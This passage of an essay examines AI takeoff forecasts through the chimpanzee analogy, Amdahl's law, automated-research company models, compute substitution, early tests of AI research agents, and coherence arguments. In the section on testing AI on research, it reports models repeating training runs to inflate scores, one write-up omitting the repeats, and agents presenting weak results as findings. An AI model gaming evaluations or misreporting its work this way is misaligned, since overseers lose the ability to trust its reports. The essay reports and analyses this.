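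Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The jump shows that the company had neglected something obvious, but it is little evidence of how sales grow at companies that don't neglect them.

Yudkowsky replied that the human case is still evidence about minds. Evolution selected our ancestors for chipping flint and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could also design a nuclear power station. He concluded that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up a huge range of unrelated abilities. He granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability on purpose, but he saw no reason to assume it would be smooth.

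Both of them could be right up to this point. The human case may show that a small change can have very wide effects, while telling us little about whether developers would find that change early or late. Ngo tried to put numbers on the disagreement by asking two questions:

- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? He gave this 50%.
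- Will people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs? He gave this 30%.

He also considered why no other animal has advanced culture, and gave each of three explanations a rough probability of being the most important one. He put 40% on culture being of little use to an animal until its other abilities are close to ours. He put 45% on evolution failing to select for culture directly, partly because language is no help without someone to talk to, and listeners need a reason to trust what they hear. He put the remaining 15% on culture being too complicated for such animals to acquire. Only the second explanation gives Christiano's view much support. If either of the others is right, the jump would come from how minds work, and AI developers might encounter it too.

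Ngo doubted that developers would do much better than evolution at spotting what they had missed. AI researchers, for example, largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. Ngo added that a late discovery could have a bigger effect than an early one, because developers would have far more computing power to use on it. Developers may also train AI on whatever is easiest to measure and neglect an important ability, as evolution neglected culture.

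One reader asked why Ngo wasn't 85% sure that Christiano was wrong. Christiano's reply seems to need a yes to both questions, and if they are independent, Ngo's probabilities give that a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance. Ngo answered that he was objecting to an objection to one piece of evidence for fast takeoff, and that an argument at that remove can't much change how likely the original claim is. He had moved only slightly towards very fast takeoff.

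Rohin Shah thought Ngo was asking the wrong first question, since humans couldn't have evolved unless simple changes made apes better at culture. He imagined studying physics and one day needing some abstract algebra, which he would learn quickly because he already knew a lot of related mathematics. A test of only his algebra would show a sudden leap, even though his physics had improved steadily the whole time. The leap would happen because he hadn't been trying to learn algebra before, not because he had overlooked it. Similarly, Shah said, evolution was selecting for offspring and not for culture, whereas people will select AI for being useful. Even if developers were as clumsy as evolution, he would expect fairly steady progress as long as they kept judging AI by its usefulness.

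Shah and Ngo did find a thought experiment on which they disagreed, in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing the ones that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys to get there much more smoothly than humans did. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the human one.

Shah seems right about what the chimpanzee comparison can show. Ngo's doubts about developers are reasonable, but they rest on the history of AI research rather than on the comparison. His worry about measurement is the most convincing. Developers already find it easier to train AI on work that a computer can score, so an ability that no test captures could lag behind for years and then improve quickly once someone finds a way to train it.

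### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, offers a more specific explanation of the jump in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. An animal learns throughout its life, but when it dies its offspring inherit only its genes, and nearly all of that learning is lost. Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. In a generation of 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, it makes

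2 × 630,000,000 ≈ 1.3 billion adjustments,

while evolution takes one step. If culture saves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still moves about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

On this account, our ancestors' brains improved smoothly, and the step to humans required no sudden change in them. The improvement made little difference until people could pass on enough of what they knew. After that, knowledge that would once have been lost began to accumulate.

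AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, and they train it on what earlier generations wrote down. Pope therefore thinks AI has already had the benefit that caused the human jump. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn from this only that they shouldn't use landmines.

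Pope's figures are very rough, since an adjustment in a brain and a change in a gene pool are different kinds of thing, but the gap between the figures is so wide that the details hardly matter. His claim that AI has no similar waste left to recover is weaker. A language model generally stops learning when its training ends. Developers then deploy millions of copies, and much of what a copy works out about a customer's software is lost when the job ends, much as a chimpanzee's best trick is lost when it dies. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory and the lack of continuous learning may be holding AI back, and that something could "click" once developers fix them.

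Some of this learning is preserved, because copies can keep notes and developers can train new models on records of old work. The size of the remaining jump depends on how much useful learning the copies do on the job, compared with what they got from training. Pope is right if they learn comparatively little on the job, but if they learn a lot, the first company to pool it all might pull ahead very quickly.

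Pope thinks a fast takeoff is still possible by two other routes. AI could do AI research, so that each improvement speeds up the next, or it could collect its own data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people do. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thinks developers could test for the risks beforehand, since weaker versions of both already exist.

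If Pope and Henrich are broadly right, humans became powerful mainly because many minds kept records and learned from each other. This fits the fast-human model, since AI copies could do these things better than people. It gives less support to the view that AI will win by having thoughts of a new kind.

### Can people follow what AI does?

The ratio holds only if AI would be beyond our understanding as well as our control. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that the comparison fails on understanding. Chimpanzees have no physics, while humans can predict where the planets will be in a thousand years. An AI could improve on that prediction, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some physics, because we have already taken it. Vinding calls this a step from zero to one, and he makes the same argument about symbolic language and about technology that builds on earlier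 technology.

Vinding quotes Hanson's reply to the idea that future machines will be "as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish". Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us because they don't seem to understand anything abstractly. Humans do, and we already have whole sciences about minds, so we should be able to understand a good deal about minds much more capable than our own. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says that even if our descendants turned the solar system into one giant computer, people today could calculate the most computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach another star.

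A person can understand the general nature of a mind without understanding why it does a particular thing. A club player who loses to Stockfish may know how chess engines work but can't explain why it moved its rook. If an AI advised a government to sell all its gold on Tuesday, knowing the speed of light wouldn't help the finance minister judge the advice.

A mathematical result gives a more direct test. Computer scientists had long assumed that two problems could not be solved substantially faster than by the standard methods. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, which takes about n² steps by the standard method. The second, APSP, is to find the shortest routes between all pairs of n places on a map, which takes about n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) proved both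 assumptions false by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, so the result matters for theory but not for practical software.

An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note that she and Alman then simplified it and strengthened the result. The model found something that specialists had missed for decades, but two specialists could still understand it well enough to improve it. No chimpanzee has ever improved a human's work in this way. Finding a proof is evidently much harder than following one, so a mind can be better than us at finding proofs and still produce ones we can follow.

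This is good evidence for Vinding, but the case favours his view. A proof has to proceed in steps that a trained reader can check, unlike a business strategy or a plan to win an election. The two people who improved this proof were also specialists, and most people could not have followed it. People who use the ratio mostly have a later and much more capable AI in mind. Their view would gain a lot if an AI produced a proof that a computer program confirmed was correct but that the best mathematicians still couldn't explain after several years of trying.

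A more immediate problem may be that people don't keep up with proofs they could understand. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited authors to five submissions each, made the submissions public under the authors' names, and asked for a video in which an author explains the work. The conference publicly listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences, though AI may not explain the whole increase.

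Asking authors to explain their work makes sense only if people can understand such papers. A chimpanzee couldn't understand a paper on 3SUM even in a thousand years, but a computer scientist with a free month might understand it quite well, especially if the AI answered questions about it. Experts would still run short of time. If an expert needs a week to digest a proof and AI produces one every hour, the expert will understand 1 in 168 of them. People in that position could check any particular thing an AI did and still have very little idea of what it was doing overall. This is close to what the fast-human model predicts, and it could leave humans with almost as little control as they would have if they were chimpanzees.

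### How far ahead AI could get

You can understand an opponent and still lose to it, so Vinding's argument about comprehension doesn't settle how much more powerful than us AI could become. He addresses that question by using chess ratings to argue against a popular picture of intelligence, in which a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, an average person 98, Einstein 100 and a future AI many hundreds. This scale places all humans close together, with a vast space above them.

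Chess looks quite different. Vinding gives a beginner a rating of about 300 and an expert 2,000 to 2,199. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2,882, and estimates for the best possible player are around 3,600. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is

2,882 − 300 = 2,582 points,

while the gap between Carlsen and perfection is only

3,600 − 2,882 = 718 points.

Chess computers also took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997, and their computing power grew about a millionfold in that time. If AI had to cross a similar range in every field, people would notice its progress before it overtook the best humans.

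But the 718 points are worth a closer look. The rating system predicts that a player who is d points behind will score, on average,

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with half a point for a draw. For d = 718 this is 0.016, or about three draws and 97 losses in every hundred games. Carlsen would understand the game perfectly well while this was happening. So even if the best people are fairly close to the ceiling in most fields, a small remaining gap could be enough for an AI to win nearly every contest that depends on skill alone.

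Vinding admits that chess is a limited game. The board is small and the game ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, which puts a low limit on how well anyone can play. Nobody knows what the limit is for designing drugs or persuading voters. Chess players also start with equal forces, while people would start any real conflict with AI holding nearly all the land, factories and weapons.

### A sample of one

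Humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and have enormous power over them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, points out that cleverer animals don't generally seem to rule over less clever ones. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, and leopards kill them. Humans are the one striking exception, so the post suggests that something sets us apart from all other animals. It leaves open whether anything similar will set AI apart from us.

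Humans also took a long time to become powerful. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago. For most of that time, people with brains like ours had no cities or metal, and a visitor might not have guessed that they would take over the planet. One person who replied to the post thought this undersells hunter-gatherers, who already depended on cooking and other techniques that they had to learn from each other. That is fair, but it also suggests that culture was important to human success, since people had brains like ours long before they gained most of their power.

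Neanderthals are the closest we have to a second case. They had brains about as large as ours, made sophisticated stone tools for well over 100,000 years, and died out, so large brains and some cumulative culture don't guarantee success. But Neanderthals were our close relatives and met our ancestors, so they are hardly an independent test. The first species to cross a threshold may also prevent others from crossing it, by taking the land and food they would have needed. If so, we should expect to find only one example, however easy the threshold is to cross.

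We also cannot tell from one example which of our peculiarities mattered. Large brains, language, accurate copying, big cooperative groups and skilful hands all developed in the same line of apes, and each suggests a different forecast. If language was the key, the jump should be mostly behind us, because AI has had language for years. If it was accurate copying, software had that before it had any intelligence. If it was the ability to keep learning for a lifetime and pass the results on, AI's jump may be still to come.

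## How much extra thinking speed achieves

A mind that thinks 50 times as fast as a person will usually get much less than 50 times as much done, because part of almost every job is waiting. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers in 1967, and people call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can't go any faster, and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole job goes

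1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

times as fast.

Suppose a chemist takes 100 days to develop a new glue, spending 80 days reading, thinking and writing and 20 days waiting for samples to set. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast gets through the 80 days of work in 1.6 days, but the samples still take 20. The project now takes 21.6 days, so it goes 4.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast mind would complete it only 5 times as fast. For the AI to complete a project 25 times as fast as a human, which is half its advantage in thinking speed, waiting could take up only about 2% of the human's time on the project.

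This assumes that the AI does the job in the same way as the chemist. It could instead use some of its extra thinking time to plan its tests more carefully. If it does three times as much thinking as the chemist and needs half as many samples, it spends 4.8 days thinking and 10 days waiting, and finishes 6.8 times as fast as the chemist. But there is presumably a limit to how much it can learn about glue without making samples.

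The time saved also depends on whether the tests can run in parallel. If the 20 days of waiting are five tests of four days each, and each test depends on the result of the last, the AI has to wait the full 20 days. If the tests don't depend on each other, it can run all five at once and finish the project in 5.6 days, about 18 times as fast as the chemist. But it would then need five laboratory benches instead of one, which faster thinking doesn't provide.

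In 2024, Amodei listed several limits on the returns to intelligence, and most of them, such as slow-growing cells and clinical trials, add to f. Missing data can be worse than a delay, because thinking faster about old results may never settle a question.

Amodei predicted that AI minds thinking up to 100 times faster than a person would speed up biology about tenfold. If speed were their only advantage, Amdahl's law would allow a tenfold gain only with waiting taking up no more than about 9% of the work. It probably takes up far more than that today. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett judged that, of 14 tasks medical scientists do, AI could do only six by reasoning alone, including just one of the five most important. If all 14 tasks took equal time and AI did those six 50 times as fast, the scientist's work would go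 only 1.7 times as fast.

Amodei's estimate could still be right, because he also expects millions of copies of the AI, which could run many more experiments in parallel, and expects AI to find faster substitutes for slow experiments. But most of the gain would have to come from these two sources rather than from faster thinking.

AI research should have less of this problem than biology, where researchers may have to wait for cells to divide. AI experiments are programs, and researchers mainly wait for time on their company's chips.

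### Three companies with the same computing

Greenblatt and Lifland's 2025 post *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to estimate how much faster AI research would go if AI did all of it. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total amount of computing but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
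| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company today | Like a leading AI company that has hired quickly | All like the 100 best in the world |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced its staff with 200,000 copies of an AI that works 50 times as fast as a person. The table gives its figures in the staff's own time, so one calendar year with 10 million chips seems to the AIs like 50 years with 200,000 chips. The factor of 50 includes a factor of three for working day and night, so the AIs need to think at most about 17 times as fast as a person.

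Greenblatt starts with NormalCorp and SlowCorp, which are easier to imagine. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. Over a full year, NormalCorp would therefore make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp with the same total computing.

He then argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar step. Both steps multiply the time available by 50. The staff grows only fivefold in the first step and 50-fold in the second, but large groups waste more of their effort on coordination and on repeating each other's work. A common way to allow for this is to assume that N times as many people do N to the power λ times as much, where the parallelisation exponent λ is less than 1. Greenblatt and Lifland use 0.7 for the first step and a much harsher 0.3 for the second:

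(4,000 ÷ 800)^0.7 = 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1

(200,000 ÷ 4,000)^0.3 = 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

With these exponents, the extra staff contribute about the same speedup in both steps. If the first step makes research at least 10 times faster, the second should too. Greenblatt's best guess for the second step is about 20 times.

Greenblatt's guess that AutomatedCorp would go 20 times as fast as NormalCorp is already far below the increase in labour. AutomatedCorp has about 50 × 3.2 = 160 times as much effective labour, even before counting the better quality of its staff. One reader of *Slow corporations* thought 10 times as fast was more likely, because big projects are hard to manage and 1,000 research groups working in parallel might come up with the same 20 insights 50 times. The exponent of 0.3 already makes a large allowance for this. Someone else in the discussion said 0.4 was about the harshest exponent they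 had heard of.

A 20-fold speed-up in improving algorithms would produce less than 20 years of AI progress in a year, because some of today's progress comes from buying more chips, and improvements get harder to find. But Greenblatt doubts the company would make less than three years of overall progress in that year, unless something outside the company stopped it.

### Slow aliens

Greenblatt uses a thought experiment to answer the objection that human researchers are already fast enough for extra speed to add little, even if SlowCorp would do badly. In it, aliens think 50 times more slowly than we do. They have as much computing as we have, and their researchers are only as good as our median ones.

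An ordinary company in the aliens' world is much like SlowCorp. If Greenblatt is right about SlowCorp, an alien would be badly wrong to argue that AI with human speed would hardly help them because chips were the real constraint. We are now asking how much AI that thinks faster than humans would help us, and we should expect a similar answer unless we have specific evidence that the benefits of speed run out at about the human level.

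This argument works well against someone who assumes that human speed happens to be about enough, but it can't hold at every speed. AutomatedCorp's researchers could use it to predict another tenfold gain from becoming another 50 times faster, and their successors could use it again. With a fixed number of chips, the gains have to stop eventually, because the researchers would already be running the best experiments available. Greenblatt accepts this, and says only that we have no particular reason to think we are close to that point.

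The two steps also differ in how much they reduce the number of chips per researcher, which might matter. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, NormalCorp has 2,500, and AutomatedCorp has one, so the first step is a reduction by a factor of 250 and the second by a factor of 2,500.

It is hard to imagine what anyone at SlowCorp would do with 625,000 chips. Another reader pointed out that the company couldn't complete a normal large training run in a week. AI developers have adapted their methods over many years to the number of people and chips they have, so SlowCorp would have to use methods designed for a very different situation. If researchers had always been this scarce, they would have automated much more of their work and found ways to finish a big training run in a day. That version of SlowCorp would still make less progress than NormalCorp, but nobody knows how much less.

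I think this is the most damaging objection to the guess about SlowCorp, and the estimate for AutomatedCorp depends on that guess. AutomatedCorp itself would have less trouble adapting, since it has 50 years of its own time to develop new methods.

### Running out of experiments

Greenblatt also considers an objection from economics. A farmer with 100 times less water grows much less wheat, but 100 times more water on the same land hardly helps. A company like NormalCorp has presumably balanced its budget so that an extra million dollars spent on salaries does about as much good as a million spent on chips. From that starting point, a large cut in labour might hurt a lot, while a large increase might help only a little.

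His first reply is that AI research now uses more than 10 million times as much computing as it did in 2012, the year of AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images. Research kept progressing throughout that increase, so he doubts that there is a narrow range in which people and chips are in balance. His second reply is that companies can't buy faster employees at any price, so they have never been able to choose how fast their employees are.

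The first reply may rest on the wrong measure. The largest training runs grew along with the total amount of computing, so the number of nearly full-size experiments a company could run may not have grown much. If researchers had never been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet, extra chips might have stopped helping long ago. One reader doubts that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models, because models that small would have been too weak to show that the methods worked.

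Suppose, using invented numbers, that AutomatedCorp's final training run takes a tenth of its computing for the year, and that an experiment is informative only if it is at least a hundredth as large as that run. Each experiment then takes a thousandth of the year's computing, so the computing left after the final run is enough for 900. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 AIs share the same number of experiments as NormalCorp's 4,000 people. The AIs have far longer to plan each one, but they may spend most of that time waiting for results or arguing about whose idea to test. If experiments a hundred times smaller are good enough, the company can run 90,000, which gives fast researchers much more to do.

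Nobody outside the leading companies knows which is closer to the truth. One person in the discussion guessed that companies usually test a new method within a factor of 100 of the final size before they trust it, since many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. But many old discoveries, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, still work in models far larger than those they were developed on.

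AutomatedCorp could also train a smaller final model. If it made the final run a thousand times smaller, it could run many experiments at nearly full size. According to one reply, this would set the company back by a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which it would make up in about ten weeks at 20 times the normal pace. This approach seems promising, though it assumes that the smaller experiments would allow the company to reach that pace.

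### How easily thinking replaces chips

Economists would describe this disagreement as one about the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies it to researchers and computing. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back however much there is of the other.

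A simple version of the formula gives labour and computing equal weight. Call the amount of labour L, the amount of computing C and the pace of research R, and set all three to 1 for NormalCorp. Then

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is exactly 1, this formula does not work, and R is instead the square root of L × C. AutomatedCorp has no more chips than NormalCorp, so C stays at 1, while L rises to about 160.

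| σ | Pace of research with 160 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47 | No limit |
| 1 | 13 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6.8 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom row applies Amdahl's law to a job that is half thinking and half waiting. Greenblatt's range of 10 to 20 requires σ to be between about 0.9 and 1.2. A fairly small change in σ determines whether research becomes a few times faster or speeds up without limit.

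Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would then speed up software progress only about 30 times. At that rate, a year's work would still be done in less than two weeks.

Erdil and Barnett think the true figure could easily be lower. They point to an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machines in American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up in the table to about five times. They are worried about a loop in which AI researchers improve their own algorithms, run more copies on the same chips, and improve the algorithms again. With σ at 0.7, the loop would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. The company would then need more chips, and AI could speed up their supply only by working throughout the factories that make them.

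Manufacturing may be a poor guide to AI research, though. A worker in a car factory can't replace a steel press by thinking harder, while a researcher with more time can sometimes design an experiment that needs a tenth of the chips. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for this field, and they don't rule out a value of 1 or more.

They also note that software libraries and AI coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research, but research has not sped up dramatically. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this if programming is only one part of the job. It is weaker evidence about AutomatedCorp, where AI does all the work that involves thinking.

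The weights matter too. If σ is 1 and labour has a weight w, the pace of research is 160 to the power w. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a weight of 0.7 in research generally, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. That would make AutomatedCorp 35 times as fast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing a weight of about two-thirds in AI research, which leaves a third for labour and makes AutomatedCorp 5.4 times as fast.

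Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies spend their money. Computing has become much cheaper relative to wages, so if companies couldn't easily replace people with chips, the share of their budgets spent on people should be growing. It isn't, which suggests that σ is above 1. But a single experiment at the frontier has become much more expensive relative to wages, and companies are spending a growing share on computing, which suggests that researchers can't easily do without such experiments and that σ is below 1. The estimate therefore depends on whether progress needs computing in general or large experiments in particular.

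A direct test would be more convincing. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they achieve. This could show whether teams make up for having few chips by thinking harder, though an experiment can't make a team 50 times faster.

### Testing AI on research

Everything so far assumes that AI can do all the thinking that research requires. If people still have to do some of it, their share adds to f. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more research out of each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only humans can do. The second can matter much more. An AI that does 80% of the work 50 times as fast as a person makes the whole job 4.6 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed raises this only to 4.8, while letting it do 95% of the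 work at the original speed raises it to 14.5.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of whether AI can invent a new training method from scratch. Owen and Bye gave two AI models 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU is the type of chip used for AI) and asked them to beat a strong older method. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen SDPO. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and would have achieved 35% if its method hadn't also made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

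Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Sol's write-up left out the repeats.

An AI 50 times as fast might have made up for this. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a real discovery. The faster AI could make 50 attempts in the time of one, with a 64% chance that at least one would succeed. But it would need 150,000 GPU-hours, and someone would have to pick out the real discovery from dozens of failures, a few of which would have good scores by luck. Extra speed helps much less if the AI can't be trusted to report which of its ideas worked.

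A lack of ideas was not the only problem. Two newer models had probably learned about SDPO in training, but neither fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after some bad results.

The test covers one invention and a handful of models, so we can't use it to estimate how often AI would succeed at other problems. It also sets a high standard, because Owen and Bye picked a human project that had already worked. Most human projects don't produce anything as good, and a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might have failed too.

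Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set a less specific task. They took the research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent, with six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

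The agents did all the engineering without help. They even proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same reasons the human reviewers later gave, the agents added caveats and continued.

The agents used little of their time well. They rushed through the early exploration in a few hours, gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten, and finished with time left over and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. It seems very unlikely that they would have written good papers even if they had been able to think 50 times faster, because they needed better judgement about what to do with the time.

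Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with a different model and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

These results may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI needs for this work are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. But in the same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

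Companies are already adding AI labour on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a person works. If all that work were as good as a person's and nothing else held research back, OpenAI's research would now go about four times as fast. The figure measures effort rather than results, so it doesn't show how close OpenAI is to that speed.

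### More ideas than anyone can test

Evidence about what slows work down is better outside AI research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. At that rate, someone who works 45 hours a week would do the same work in 38, or about 1.2 times as fast. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research.

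Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 41% of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running physical experiments or collecting data. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

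Science can still be speeding up while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Imagine a laboratory that can test ten ideas a month and used to come up with ten. If AI helps it come up with 500, the backlog grows by 490 a month, but the laboratory can now pick the ten most promising ideas to test. Discoveries could then become much more frequent without more tests, but the extra ideas are worth very little unless the scientists can tell which ones are good.

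The survey can't distinguish between these cases, because it collected scientists' reports about their backlogs but no count of their discoveries. Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted people who use AI a lot. The scientists were using AI as a tool, so their answers are only indirect evidence about what a laboratory of fast AI researchers would do.

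In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though they all used a ChatGPT plan for researchers and the study came from OpenAI. Reading and writing, which have little to do with how long an experiment takes, made up more than half of the average scientist's use of ChatGPT for science.

The gains should differ a lot between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, so a mathematician who thinks 50 times faster might get nearly 50 times as much done. Someone who predicts what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments involving animals are much harder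 to automate.

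## Whether capable AI must act as an expected utility maximiser

A forecaster has to know how an AI makes choices, however fast it thinks. Omohundro argued that a powerful AI would remove its own irrational habits because they get in the way of its goals. Many supporters of the ideal-agent model also argue from decision theory that a clever trader can take money from an agent whose choices are inconsistent and give it nothing in return.

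### Money pumps

Suppose an AI that orders lunch for an office prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. It will pay a cent to swap any pizza for one it prefers. It has a mushroom pizza when it meets a trader.

- The AI pays a cent to swap mushroom for pineapple.
- It pays a cent to swap pineapple for onion.
- It pays a cent to swap onion for mushroom.

It now has the pizza it started with and three cents less. At one trade per second, it would lose $864 a day. No set of scores could produce these choices, because onion would have to score higher than pineapple, pineapple higher than mushroom, and mushroom higher than onion.

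Yudkowsky uses a similar pizza example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He calls the AI's strategy dominated, meaning that another available strategy does better in some way the AI cares about and no worse in any other. Here the better strategy is to keep the first pizza.

Some money pumps exploit less obvious inconsistencies. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* simplifies a famous one, the Allais paradox. Offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 10% chance of $1 million or a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

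u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million).

The second implies that 0.09 × u($5 million) > 0.1 × u($1 million), which is the same as

0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million).

They can't both be true. A trader can profit from this by giving you a switch that starts at a 10% chance of $1 million. You pay a cent to move it to a 9% chance of $5 million. The trader then rolls a ten-sided die. If it shows anything but a 9, you get nothing, whatever the switch setting. If it shows a 9, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so you pay another cent to move the switch back. Either way, you end up a cent or two worse off than if you had left the switch alone.

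Yudkowsky also gives an example without a trader. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines could have saved 30 lives for the same money. An administrator who misses no such improvements will act as though a life has a single price, at least when each purchase is small compared with the budget.

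The hospital example is a better argument than the pizza example because it requires only that resources be wasted, not that someone seek out an agent to exploit. But the administrator already wants as much as possible of one thing, so the example can't show that an AI would want to maximise anything in the first place.

### From money pumps to a forecast

The argument about AI has three steps:

1. An agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser will accept some series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
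2. Advanced AI won't accept such trades, because its developers, its competitors or the AI itself will make sure of it.
3. So advanced AI will act like an expected utility maximiser.

If the argument that a capable AI must maximise expected utility worked, a forecaster could know the general form of the AI's choices without knowing how it was trained.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems people cite for the first step proves it.

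| Result | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they meet the four axioms |
| Savage's theorem | The same kind of result, but it works out the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall |
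| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, it avoids dominated strategies only by maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities |

The first two are representation theorems. They show which preferences a utility function can represent and do not involve losing money. The Dutch book arguments do involve losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, but it applies only to an agent that can already rank everything.

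### Options an agent can't rank

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you might still prefer neither after someone adds a dollar to the egg. A preferential gap violates the completeness axiom, and no utility function can represent it, because equal utilities would mean indifference and unequal utilities would mean a preference. You could still pick one if you had to, but an arbitrary pick isn't evidence that you value them equally.

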